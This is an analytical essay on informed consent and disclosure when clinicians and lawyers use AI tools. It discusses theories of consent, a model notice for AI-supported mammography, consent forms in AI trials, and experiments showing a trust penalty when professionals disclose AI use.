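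To authorise a treatment, a patient must also understand that she is giving the doctor the right to proceed and taking on some of the responsibility herself. Merely submitting to medical authority is not enough, and Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who does so with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. A patient may leave every decision to her doctor, but if she says "do whatever you think best", she has chosen to rely on that doctor's thinking. If she doesn't know that the doctor relies heavily on software, it is doubtful that her permission extends to the software.

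O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), argues that autonomy is the wrong foundation for informed consent, because consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as independent ones. On this view, the procedures are meant to assure people that nobody has deceived or coerced them, and long tick-box forms do this badly. O'Neill would give patients a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent where that is still possible. A patient who decides after hearing only a little has judged that information sufficient.

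O'Neill is much stricter about what consent covers. People consent to an action under a description, and they don't automatically consent to everything the description implies. At Alder Hey Hospital in England, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents' objection was logically sound. By the same reasoning, a patient who agrees to "AI-assisted care" has not agreed to let a program decide whether she needs a biopsy.

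The weakness of this approach is that patients have to know what to ask. A woman who assumes that two radiologists will read her mammogram has no reason to request a leaflet about why there is now only one. The short first explanation therefore has to include whatever would surprise her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* raises another difficulty. A doctor who explains a serious risk well but then notices that the patient has misunderstood it should try again, even though the doctor has deceived nobody, so preventing deception can't be the explanation's only purpose.

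In *Informed Consent* (2021), Millum and Bromwich reject many writers' assumption that a person must understand everything a professional must disclose in order to give valid consent. If the assumption were true, much medical research would lack valid consent. In one study they cite, 29% of US cancer patients in clinical trials wrongly believed that the treatment being tested had already been proved the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

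Their main argument compares two researchers testing the same drug. The first knows about risks A and B. She describes them to a volunteer and adds that there may be unknown risks. The second also knows about risk C, but gives her volunteer the same explanation. Both volunteers understand the same facts, yet only the first has given valid consent, so the difference must lie in what the second researcher did. By withholding C, she took control of a decision that belonged to the volunteer.

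Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements. A professional must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the person would reasonably expect to hear it. The person has to understand only that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be agreeing to. He can give valid consent without understanding the risks. When a lot is at stake, the professional has a further duty to help him decide well. In their example, Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of a brain implant. Billy's consent may be valid, but the doctor should still hesitate to enrol him.

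Suppose one clinic gives a woman a clear leaflet about the software that reads mammograms, and she throws it away unread. Another clinic gives a second woman no leaflet. Neither woman knows about the software, so on Faden and Beauchamp's account neither has authorised its use. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the first woman can still validly agree to the mammogram, but the second woman's consent may be invalid if her clinic withheld something that would have changed her mind.

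Their account suits AI better, because a clinic controls what it discloses but can't make anyone listen. Substantial understanding is also a demanding test for people who would rather not hear the details. Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, object that this test keeps people with less understanding out of research even when joining would probably suit their preferences. The same objection applies when a patient trusts her doctor and has no interest in the software.

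But Millum and Bromwich's account has a gap that matters for AI. A doctor can't withhold what she doesn't know, so one who has never asked how a system performs can obtain valid consent because of her ignorance. They reply that she has failed in a different duty, to keep up her expertise. That may be enough for a lone researcher who has missed some journal articles, but in a hospital, the vendor and the managers who bought the system may know about a weakness unknown to the doctor. It would make more sense to treat the hospital as the party asking for consent and require it to disclose what anyone there knows.

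### Does an unexplainable model rule out consent?

Many AI systems reach their answers in ways that nobody, including the doctor, can explain to the patient. Some ethicists think this undermines consent. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus.

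The usual reply, similar to Cohen's point about aspirin, is that patients already consent to paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants, even though how these drugs work is partly or entirely unclear.

All three accounts of consent support this reply. A patient can understand that a program will read her scan, and permit it, without knowing how the program works, just as she can agree to take lithium without knowing what it does in the brain. That meets Millum and Bromwich's standard. A doctor who admits that nobody can say why the program gave its answer has deceived no one, so O'Neill should have no objection either. Faden and Beauchamp require more understanding, but mainly of the action the patient is authorising. If a particular patient would refuse an answer that came without reasons, the doctor should tell her that the program gives none.

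The argument covers only models that are too complicated to explain. A model can also be opaque because its developer keeps information secret, such as test results showing that it misses more tumours in dense breasts. Such secrecy is much more like the researcher's concealment of risk C than like a drug's unknown mechanism, so a patient's consent to taking such a drug does not justify it.

The comparison with drugs is weaker in another respect. Researchers usually expect a drug that worked in a trial to work in ordinary practice too, while a model can do well in one hospital and badly in another in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. They reply that transparent development would reveal such problems,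 and that a model that gives reasons can also fail in a new setting. They seem right, because patients there needed someone to test the system in that hospital, and an explanation of each answer would not have replaced the test.

Critics also point out that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows her own reasons for choosing it. If her patient differs greatly from the people in the trials, she can choose something else. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same with an opaque model, by comparing the patient with the people whose data trained it. That works only if the developer publishes information about those people and the doctor reads it.

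The strongest case for explanations concerns good care more than consent. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis, partly out of respect for the patient's dignity. Blackman and Veerapen respond that doctors often diagnose idiopathic illnesses, those with no known cause, and nobody thinks this invalidates consent to treatment. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor who can't name the cause can still describe the symptoms and tests that led to her diagnosis, whereas a doctor who passes on a model's answer may have no grounds to offer except the model's track record. The patient has lost something, but she can still consent to treatment if she knows the diagnosis rests on that record.

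A patient can validly consent to the use of a model that no one can explain, provided that someone has tested it and she is told how well it did. She could also agree to an untested model, as volunteers in trials do, if the doctor made clear that it was untested. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque systems convincing when the systems act autonomously, because no clinician then weighs the answer against other evidence. Treatment recommendations need more explanation than readings of scans because they can have values built into them, as Watson for Oncology's did.

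### The minimum a person needs to grasp

If the workings of a model can remain unexplained, a person deciding whether to let it share in a professional's judgment still needs to grasp six things:

1. which judgment the professional is delegating
2. how the system performs against the realistic alternative
3. what the human check consists of
4. what happens to her data
5. what refusing would mean
6. who answers for errors.

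A person must understand which task the AI will do, because otherwise agreement to one use of AI can pass for agreement to another. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 patients in New York who had experience of ambient scribes. Of these patients, 63.1% were comfortable with AI that wrote routine notes, but only 42.7% were comfortable with AI-supported treatment plans and 30.1% with AI-supported diagnosis. If a clinic asked them about "AI in your visit" and treated a yes as consent to a diagnostic tool, it would be wrong about many of them.

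A patient needs to know how an AI program's accuracy compares with what she would otherwise get. A program that finds 80% of cancers detects more than the usual method if that method finds 74%, but even a program that finds 95% would miss more than a nearby specialist who finds 98%. In a town with no eye specialist, the alternative could be a three-month wait. Likewise, a client whose lawyer uses AI to value her claim needs to know whether such estimates come closer to real verdicts than the lawyer's own. If nobody has measured this, the lawyer should tell her so.

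The human check is the item most easily described in a way that is true but misleading. "A doctor reviews every result" is true of both a radiologist who studies the scan before seeing the software's answer and one who approves forty reports in ten minutes. Most patients would probably picture the first. Millum and Bromwich count this sort of omission as deception. In their example, a doctor doesn't mention the headache that affects up to a third of people after a lumbar puncture, so patients assume there is no such risk. A patient should be told who checks the AI's answer, whether that person forms an opinion before seeing it, and, if the clinic knows, how often the check misses errors.

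People have to be told what will happen to their data before the system runs, because a patient who learns afterwards that a company has kept a recording of her visit may be unable to get it back. Existing rules cover this item best. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to explain the risks of entering client information into a self-learning tool, but its list of what they must explain to get consent doesn't include the human check or who is responsible for mistakes.

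A patient who doesn't know what would happen if she refused may agree because she is afraid of losing her appointment, when the doctor would happily have typed the notes herself. Or she may refuse on principle without realising that she will wait six weeks longer for a result. Millum and Bromwich count knowing how to refuse among the few things necessary for valid consent, yet one of the patients in New York had to ask, "Can I opt out?"

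The last item follows from Faden and Beauchamp's point that people who authorise something take on part of the responsibility for it. A patient who signs a form about AI could reasonably wonder whether she has agreed to bear the consequences of the software's mistakes. Patients also disagree about who is responsible. For medical errors linked to scribes, 64.1% of those in New York held physicians accountable, 24.3% vendors and 10.7% hospitals. For breaches of data security, 76.7% held vendors accountable. A patient who expects the vendor to compensate her should know if the hospital has agreed to a contract under which the vendor will not.

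The patient needs to understand some of these items better than others. Under Millum and Bromwich's distinction, she must understand the delegated judgment, the check and the use of her data, because together they describe what she is permitting. She must also know how to refuse. The clinic must clearly explain the performance figures and who answers for errors, but she can consent without remembering them. If the AI is choosing between surgery and monitoring, the doctor should make sure she understands the figures too.

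### A disclosure for breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI-supported group, the software marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists. About 90% went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

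Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which is 12% fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

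A clinic that quoted only the first pair of percentages could mislead people. A woman might think that AI had spared seven in every hundred women with breast cancer a missed diagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the number of cancers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. For every 10,000 women, the calculation is:

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Share found at screening |
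| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AI | 64 | 15.5 | 64 ÷ 79.5 = 80.5% |
| Without AI | 50 | 17.6 | 50 ÷ 67.6 = 74% |

The percentage rose mostly because screening found 14 more cancers, and only slightly because fewer appeared later. Those later cases, called interval cancers, fell by about 2 per 10,000 women, but the confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* ranges from 7 fewer to 3 more. Finding the extra cancers was probably a benefit, since most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm.

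An imaginary clinic using the Swedish method could give women the following notice. The trial figures are real, but the arrangements for data, refusal and responsibility are invented.

> We use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and sorts the mammograms into those that need one radiologist and those that need two. For about nine women in ten, one radiologist reads the images; without the software, two would. A radiologist always decides whether to call you back. Researchers in Sweden compared the two methods. For every 10,000 women screened with the software, screening found 64 cancers, and about 16 more appeared within roughly two years. With two radiologists and no software, screening found 50, and about 18 more appeared later. The small difference in later cancers may be due to chance. With either method, about 150 women who did not have cancer had to come back for more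 tests. We do not yet know whether our own results are as good. Your images stay on the hospital's computers, and the software company cannot keep them or use them for training. You can choose to have two radiologists read your images without the software by telling reception before your appointment. Your result may take a week longer, but you will keep your place in the screening programme. The hospital is responsible for your result, even if the software made the mistake. We can give you a longer leaflet if you want to know more.

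The notice takes about a minute to read and covers all six items. It follows O'Neill's advice by leaving the confidence intervals and the debate about harmless cancers to the longer leaflet. A nurse could check a woman's understanding by asking who will read her mammogram and what will happen if she says no to the software. If the woman can answer both questions, she knows what she is agreeing to, even if she has forgotten the numbers.

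Many clinics would be tempted to use something shorter:

> The clinic may use artificial intelligence and other technologies in connection with your care. By signing this form, you consent to such use.

This clause covers none of the six items. It might count as effective consent where the rules are loose, but a woman who signed it has not agreed to lose the second radiologist, just as the parents at Alder Hey had not agreed to the removal of organs. Adding that "a radiologist reviews every mammogram" would make the clause worse, because that is true of both methods and would reassure her while hiding the main change.

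The change to a single reader is also the best reason to notify women at all. The trial gives them good grounds to accept the new method, and many would probably be pleased to hear about it. But most mammograms now have one human reader instead of two, and a woman could care about that even if the average results are better.

### What AI trials tell their participants

One would expect medical research to have the best consent forms, since ethics committees usually review them. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su et al., 2026) examined the consent documents of 114 trials involving AI on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

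In 66 of the documents (58%), the researchers did not disclose the type of AI or its purpose. Only 34 of the registry entries omitted this, so some researchers gave the registry details that they left out of the participants' form. Another 21 documents (18.4%) mentioned no risks. All of them guaranteed the right to withdraw, but 51 (44.7%) did not explain what would happen to the person's data after withdrawal, and only 4 offered a choice.

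The documents were also hard to read. Su and colleagues set a limit of 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading, and used a readability formula that estimates the years of education needed to understand a text. Only 16 documents (14%) were both short enough and below college level. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read than the rest. Thirteen forms had a visual aid, but only one of those aids explained what the AI did.

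Su and colleagues propose a checklist of minimum requirements in five groups:

- **The AI system:** its type, role and level of autonomy, any departure from standard care, and how participants will interact with it.
- **Risks and benefits:** equal prominence for both, including algorithmic risks such as bias, and an admission of what remains uncertain.
- **Readability:** the limits on length and difficulty, a visual aid that the researchers have tested, and layered or interactive forms where feasible.
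- **Data:** what researchers collect, where they store it, who has access, and what happens to it after withdrawal.
- **Continuing support:** updates when the system changes, several ways to ask questions, and staff who can explain AI.

Three medical experts and one lawyer rated the requirements out of 5. Data governance scored highest, at 4.9, and readability lowest, at 3.7. That order is a little worrying, because people can't learn about their data from a form they can't read.

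The checklist covers the delegated judgment and the data well. It partly covers the human check, because researchers must state the system's autonomy, and participants would learn whether the AI advises or decides. But it doesn't require researchers to compare results with and without the AI, or to name who is responsible for errors. It also requires them to state the type of AI, such as machine learning or deep learning, but few participants could use that information, and it wouldn't tell a person who will read her scan.

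Su and colleagues measured what was written, not what participants understood, and researchers may have explained more in person. Their results are therefore stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor understanding.

### When more detail changes the answer

The fall in consent to scribes that Gilly cites, from 81.6% to 55.3%, comes from a study by Lawrence and colleagues. They surveyed the 103 patients through a commercial research platform, and also observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who were trying out ambient scribes at NYU Langone Health. Given a basic description of the technology, 84 patients consented to its use, but only 57 did when given a longer description with details about its AI features, data storage and corporate involvement.

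So at least 27 patients, about a quarter of the total, accepted the short version but refused the longer one. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a clinic that knew these details and gave such patients only the short version would not have obtained valid consent, because it would have withheld information that changed their answer.

The study was not randomised, and Lawrence and colleagues say they cannot establish causes. The patients were answering a survey, so they did not have to refuse a doctor in person. Most had a college degree and all spoke English. Reading a longer text about data storage may have made some of them suspicious, whatever it contained.

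Patients also received the three kinds of detail together, so it is unclear which contributed most to the drop. Their other answers suggest it was the details about the data and the companies. Of the 103 patients, 61 did not want the vendor to receive their data, and 101 rated knowing who had access to the recordings as important or very important to their decision. A clinic could learn more by adding one detail at a time for different groups of patients.

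Many clinicians in the study were unsure how the vendor stored or secured the recordings, and one became uncomfortable on learning that the vendor could keep the audio for up to a year and use it to improve the product. Asking each doctor to explain everything from memory would therefore not work. The hospital should write the explanation, because it negotiated the contract.

Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of a large Californian health system that used standard notices, such as signs or a spoken explanation, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused AI scribes. Patients there may have been content, or the notices may not have mentioned what would have bothered them. If patients mainly object to the audio being stored, a hospital could delete it as soon as the doctor approves the note, and say so in the notice.

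## How disclosure changes trust and choices

Patients say they want to be told when their doctors use AI, and most of Pew's respondents considered this extremely or very important. Yet in experiments, people tend to think less of a doctor who tells them. Whether that is a good reason for doctors to keep quiet depends on why people react this way and whether they would do the same in a real clinic.

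### Advertising a doctor who uses AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors, like those on billboards or social media. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, one whose advertisements did not mention AI and three whose advertisements said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

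| Average rating | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI significantly lowered every rating. The three AI groups did not differ significantly from one another, so ratings fell nearly as much for a doctor who used AI only for paperwork as for one who used it to choose treatments.

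These effects are fairly small. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers, ranged from 0.16 to 0.41. The largest value was for willingness to book with a doctor who used AI for treatment. A randomly chosen person who saw no mention of AI would be more willing to book than a randomly chosen person who saw that the doctor used it for treatment roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

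Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, ran a similar experiment with 1,030 US adults. Each participant saw three advertisements. For some participants, all three said that the doctor used AI for diagnosis and therapy, and for the others, all three said that the doctor never did. People who saw the AI version were less willing to book, to follow the doctor's treatment plan or to recommend the doctor to a friend, and more likely to want a second opinion. They also would not travel as far, wait as long or pay as much. The researchers call this drop in ratings an "AI-use penalty". The statement about AI explained about 7% of the variation in willingness to book but only 1% of the variation in what people would pay. The doctor's age, gender and race did not significantly change the penalty.

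The researchers chose "never uses AI" as the comparison because people who see no statement may assume anything about the doctor's use of AI. But a doctor who decides not to disclose AI use will normally say nothing, and few could truthfully promise never to use it. Such a promise may itself attract people, so the gap between the two advertisements probably exaggerates what a doctor loses by mentioning AI. The 2025 experiment is a better guide to that loss.

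### The penalty outside medicine

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, found a similar penalty in many other kinds of work. *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments in which people had less trust in supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds that disclosed using AI. The more than 5,000 participants included legal analysts, hiring managers and investors (University of Arizona, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

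Trust fell regardless of how the disclosure was worded, and even when disclosure was compulsory. It fell less among people who liked technology and believed AI to be accurate. It fell most when a third party exposed someone who had used AI without disclosing it.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to legitimacy, or whether people think someone is doing a job properly. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality, commitment and authenticity. Roughly, people doubt that someone who discloses using AI is working in the normal way, making a real effort or producing something of their own. If typicality were the whole explanation, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. Doubts about effort could easily last longer, because people often use AI to save effort.

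Experiments on legal advice suggest that the penalty may have more to do with the professional than with the advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) asked lay people how willing they would be to act on advice written by lawyers or by a language model. Participants who did not know the source preferred the model's advice, while those who did know were about equally willing to act on either. A client who learns that her own lawyer used AI is in a different position, because she is paying for that lawyer's judgment and may wonder whether she received it.

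The amount of detail in a disclosure can also affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on AI in news writing, a detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust and their rate of subscribing, but a one-line disclosure did not. Both led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. About two-thirds of the readers still said they preferred the detailed version. Most of the others wanted one line with more information available on request, which is close to O'Neill's advice on consent forms.

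### When AI writes the better message

Most of these experiments can't separate people's opinion of the AI's work from their opinion of the label. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the two in an experiment with 1,455 members of a volunteer panel at Duke University Health System. The researchers made up three patient messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote one reply to each message and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which doctors checked and barely changed. The researchers then labelled each reply as written by a doctor or by AI, sometimes falsely, or left it unlabelled.

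The panel rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But a label saying an AI wrote the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 compared with a label naming a doctor. It made no significant difference whether the label was true, or whether the message was about a refill or a possible cancer.

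The effects of author and label did not significantly interact, so they can be added. An AI-written reply with an honest label should score about 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a doctor. A clinic that switched to AI drafts and said so would therefore still have more satisfied patients than before, though disclosure would reduce the improvement by a little under a third. The exact figure is doubtful, since the AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than the doctors', and the panel was older and better educated than average. But the result usefully qualifies the advertising experiments, in which people learned about the AI without seeing anything it had done.

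Unlabelled replies scored about the same as replies labelled as a doctor's, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assumed a doctor had written them. If so, a clinic that sends AI-written replies without a label benefits from a false belief, even though it has not lied. The panel's favourite disclosure, the first choice of 33%, said the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That wording would also mislead patients if the doctor had hardly changed the AI's draft.

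### Patients' reactions to different kinds of help

Advertisements contain very little information about what the AI does. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) gave participants more detail. They asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor, including an emergency and a routine screening. Depending on the group, the doctor used no AI, software that highlighted features in retinal images, or software that also suggested a diagnosis.

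Trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 on a seven-point scale without AI, 5.37 with the highlighting software and 5.00 with the diagnostic software. Only the diagnostic software lowered trust significantly. People also worried more that the doctor would overlook what was particular about them, but their willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not change significantly.

Some participants wrote that the doctor should make her own diagnosis before looking at the software's, so the researchers tested this with another 570 people. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower with diagnostic software than with highlighting software. When she formed her own opinion first, the gap shrank to 0.18 points and was no longer statistically significant. In this experiment, diagnostic software did reduce willingness to follow the advice, by about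 half a point when the doctor looked at the images and output together.

Even without legal training, people seem to distinguish between a doctor who uses AI as a tool and one who may be delegating judgment to it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 advertisements, where AI for paperwork did nearly as much damage as AI for diagnosis. The most likely explanation is that people who read that a doctor "uses AI" assume the worst unless they are also told how she uses it and can judge for themselves. However, the German participants were 25 years old on average and mostly women, and older patients may react differently.

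Doctors make a similar distinction when judging each other. *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an experiment with 276 clinicians at a large hospital system. Participants rated a colleague who avoided AI as the most competent, followed by one who used it only to verify a decision, and then one who relied mainly on it.

A patient's reaction may also depend on whether the AI agrees with the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a treatment and then consulted an AI system for a second opinion. Participants found the recommendation more credible when the system agreed, but thought the medicine less certain and the doctor lazier when it disagreed.

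A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion, considers it and rejects it has used her judgment about as fully as she could, yet she looks lazy. She will be tempted to mention the AI only when it agrees with her. If she did, her patients would hear about AI mainly as reassurance and would seldom learn that it had disagreed with her.

### Information that makes people more willing

Telling people only that AI is involved gives them no basis for judging it. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash, where an AI system would make the first diagnosis from a photograph. Participants saw pairs of visits in which six features varied at random, and chose one visit from each pair. This method, called a conjoint study, shows how much each feature affects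 people's choices when they have to trade one against another.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
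| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration | Not approved | 11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | 11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 |

Performance mattered most, and trust followed much the same pattern as choice. Every visit involved AI, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred a visit without it, but it does show that they respond to the kind of information a proper disclosure contains. When participants read that the AI had learned mostly from white, male and wealthy patients, they were no less likely to choose the visit than when they read nothing about the data. This should encourage candour, since a hospital that admitted this weakness would apparently put off no more patients than one that kept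 silent.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found similar results among 340 US patients, who compared information labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, a health care provider's oversight and evidence of improvement over usual care each made patients 14.1% to 19.3% more likely to trust the device. The privacy terms had less influence, whereas people's objections in the scribe study appeared to be mostly about data. This may be because a scribe records a private conversation and sends it to a company, while the privacy terms on the smartwatch labels differed only in whether patients had to opt in to data sharing or opt out of it.

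A hospital that wanted only to maximise trust could misuse these findings by writing a notice that mentions regulatory approval and a doctor's oversight but leaves out anything awkward. Patients in both studies responded to a statement that a clinician was involved, but they could not know how carefully that clinician would check. Telling patients that "a doctor reviews every result" is therefore likely to raise trust even if each review takes ten seconds.

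### Patients who disagree with each other

Some patients want to know about AI and others really don't, a difference that averages don't show. For *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), Foresman, Biro and colleagues held a two-hour session with 17 patients and family members near Washington, D.C. Many of them wanted to hear about an ambient scribe before the appointment, and one wanted time to "know about it, think about it, review it" before deciding. They were comfortable with the scribe itself, which they rated 4.24 out of 5, and with software that helped a radiologist (4.00). But they gave 1.68 to a computer-generated human who would tell a patient by video that she had diabetes.

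In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants in focus groups on heart care generally said that a doctor's use of AI would not change their opinion of the doctor. Many took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. Some had known their doctors for years and judged them on that experience. In *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, however, some teenagers felt that using AI in a consultation could suggest that the doctor was less competent.

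Patients with the same disease and the same hospital can disagree too. Of the 51 men who answered a questionnaire for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 45% would use AI tools in their own diagnosis, 45% were unsure and 10% would not. In the focus groups, the man who compared AI to a plumber's tools saw no benefit in hearing about it. Another man thought patients should know so they could decide whether to go ahead with an intervention. AI involvement would be material to him in the strictest sense, because it could change his decision.

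The physicians in the same study were just as divided. Some thought respect for patients' autonomy required them to mention AI that contributed to a decision. A radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear, and a urologist pointed out that doctors already give patients one main line of reasoning and leave out the discussions behind it. Several worried about software that flags too much, since a patient who sees a false alarm may become anxious and want unnecessary tests.

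In Northern Ireland, one member of the public interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* compared using AI to a doctor consulting a colleague, and saw no need for consent as long as a qualified person made the final decision. A radiographer opposed telling patients about the AI at every stage because an "irrational fear of computers making decisions" might lead some to decide badly.

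A doctor can't tell by looking whether a patient wants information about AI. Cavalier and colleagues consider letting each patient choose ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. A clinic could at least ask once, at registration. But a patient can only sensibly decline the details if she knows roughly what they are about, so even a patient who declines would need a sentence saying what the AI does.

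### Why silence pays

Doctors who disclose their use of AI are at a disadvantage to colleagues who say nothing. Few patients seem to be told when AI is used. In a 2026 survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, only 9% of adults aged 50 and over said that a provider had ever explained the use of AI in their care. This may have innocent causes, such as lack of time, but doctors also have an incentive not to disclose.

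Schilke and Reimann's finding about exposure gives professionals a reason to be open, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's trust falls by 10 points if a doctor discloses her use of AI and by 20 if someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, silence lowers trust by 2 points on average, so the doctor keeps more trust by saying nothing. Disclosure preserves more trust only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. For most doctors the chance is probably far below that, because patients would notice little sign that software had read a scan, but it is much higher for a lawyer whose brief cites an invented case.

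If everyone had to disclose their use of AI, doctors who already do so would no longer lose patients to competitors who use it without saying so. At present, a patient who dislikes an advertisement that mentions AI can book with another doctor who may use the same software and not mention it. Trust might still fall, since compulsory disclosure did not remove the trust penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, but it would fall for all doctors who use AI.

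### Is the penalty a reason to say nothing?

The argument for silence is strongest if disclosure harms patients. In the 2026 advertising experiment, people were less willing to follow the treatment plan of a doctor who used AI. If real patients stopped taking effective medicines because their doctor had mentioned using AI, the radiographer in Northern Ireland would have a valid argument.

But the court in *Canterbury* rejected a very similar argument when it held that a doctor may not withhold a risk merely because the patient might refuse treatment. Silence also preserves only the trust that patients would withdraw if they knew more, and the doctor risks a larger loss of trust later. If patients react badly to a vague mention of AI, the obvious remedy is to tell them what it does, how well it works and who makes the decision. The German experiments suggest that clinics could also remove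 much of the problem by having doctors judge first, provided that they do so in practice.

The penalty is some evidence that AI involvement is material, because people who are less willing to book with a doctor who uses AI are giving that fact weight. But it can't be sufficient evidence, since patients also rate doctors differently according to race, gender and age, and, as Hatherley argued, a prejudice does not create a duty to disclose. The reaction to AI for paperwork looks a little like prejudice, or at least vague unease. The reaction to diagnostic software is easier to justify. It was strongest when the doctor had not formed her own opinion first, and patients have a legitimate interest in whether their doctor has done so. The experiments therefore provide much stronger support for a duty to disclose AI that may settle a diagnosis than for a duty to disclose every AI tool.

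The penalty may also arise mainly in hypothetical choices. An advertisement for an unfamiliar doctor contains only a few facts, so a line about AI stands out, whereas real patients also consider how soon they can get an appointment and whether they like the doctor. The focus groups on heart care suggest that a long relationship with a doctor matters more to patients than software does. Very few patients refused scribes in the Californian health system that used standard notices, although those notices may have told them little.

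It is less clear whether the penalty will fade. Cavalier and colleagues think that patients may get used to AI-written messages, and the role of typicality in Schilke and Reimann's explanation also suggests that the penalty could fade. But Reimann found that people who used AI frequently still trusted its users less, and in the 2026 advertising experiment the penalty was larger among people under 45. The age result came from an unplanned analysis and needs confirmation. If it holds up, the penalty may persist even in a generation that is comfortable with AI. The two advertising experiments, from January and November 2025, can't be used to tell whether the penalty is changing over time because they used different comparisons.

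### The field data that would settle it

Hospitals could test how disclosure changes patients' choices by randomising real notices. When a hospital introduces an AI diagnostic tool, it could give patients at some clinics a specific notice about it and give the others only the general information they already receive. Researchers would then compare how often patients in each group keep their appointments, change doctors, ask for second opinions and collect their prescriptions. Where the law already requires a notice, as in Texas, the hospital could compare a vague notice with a specific one.

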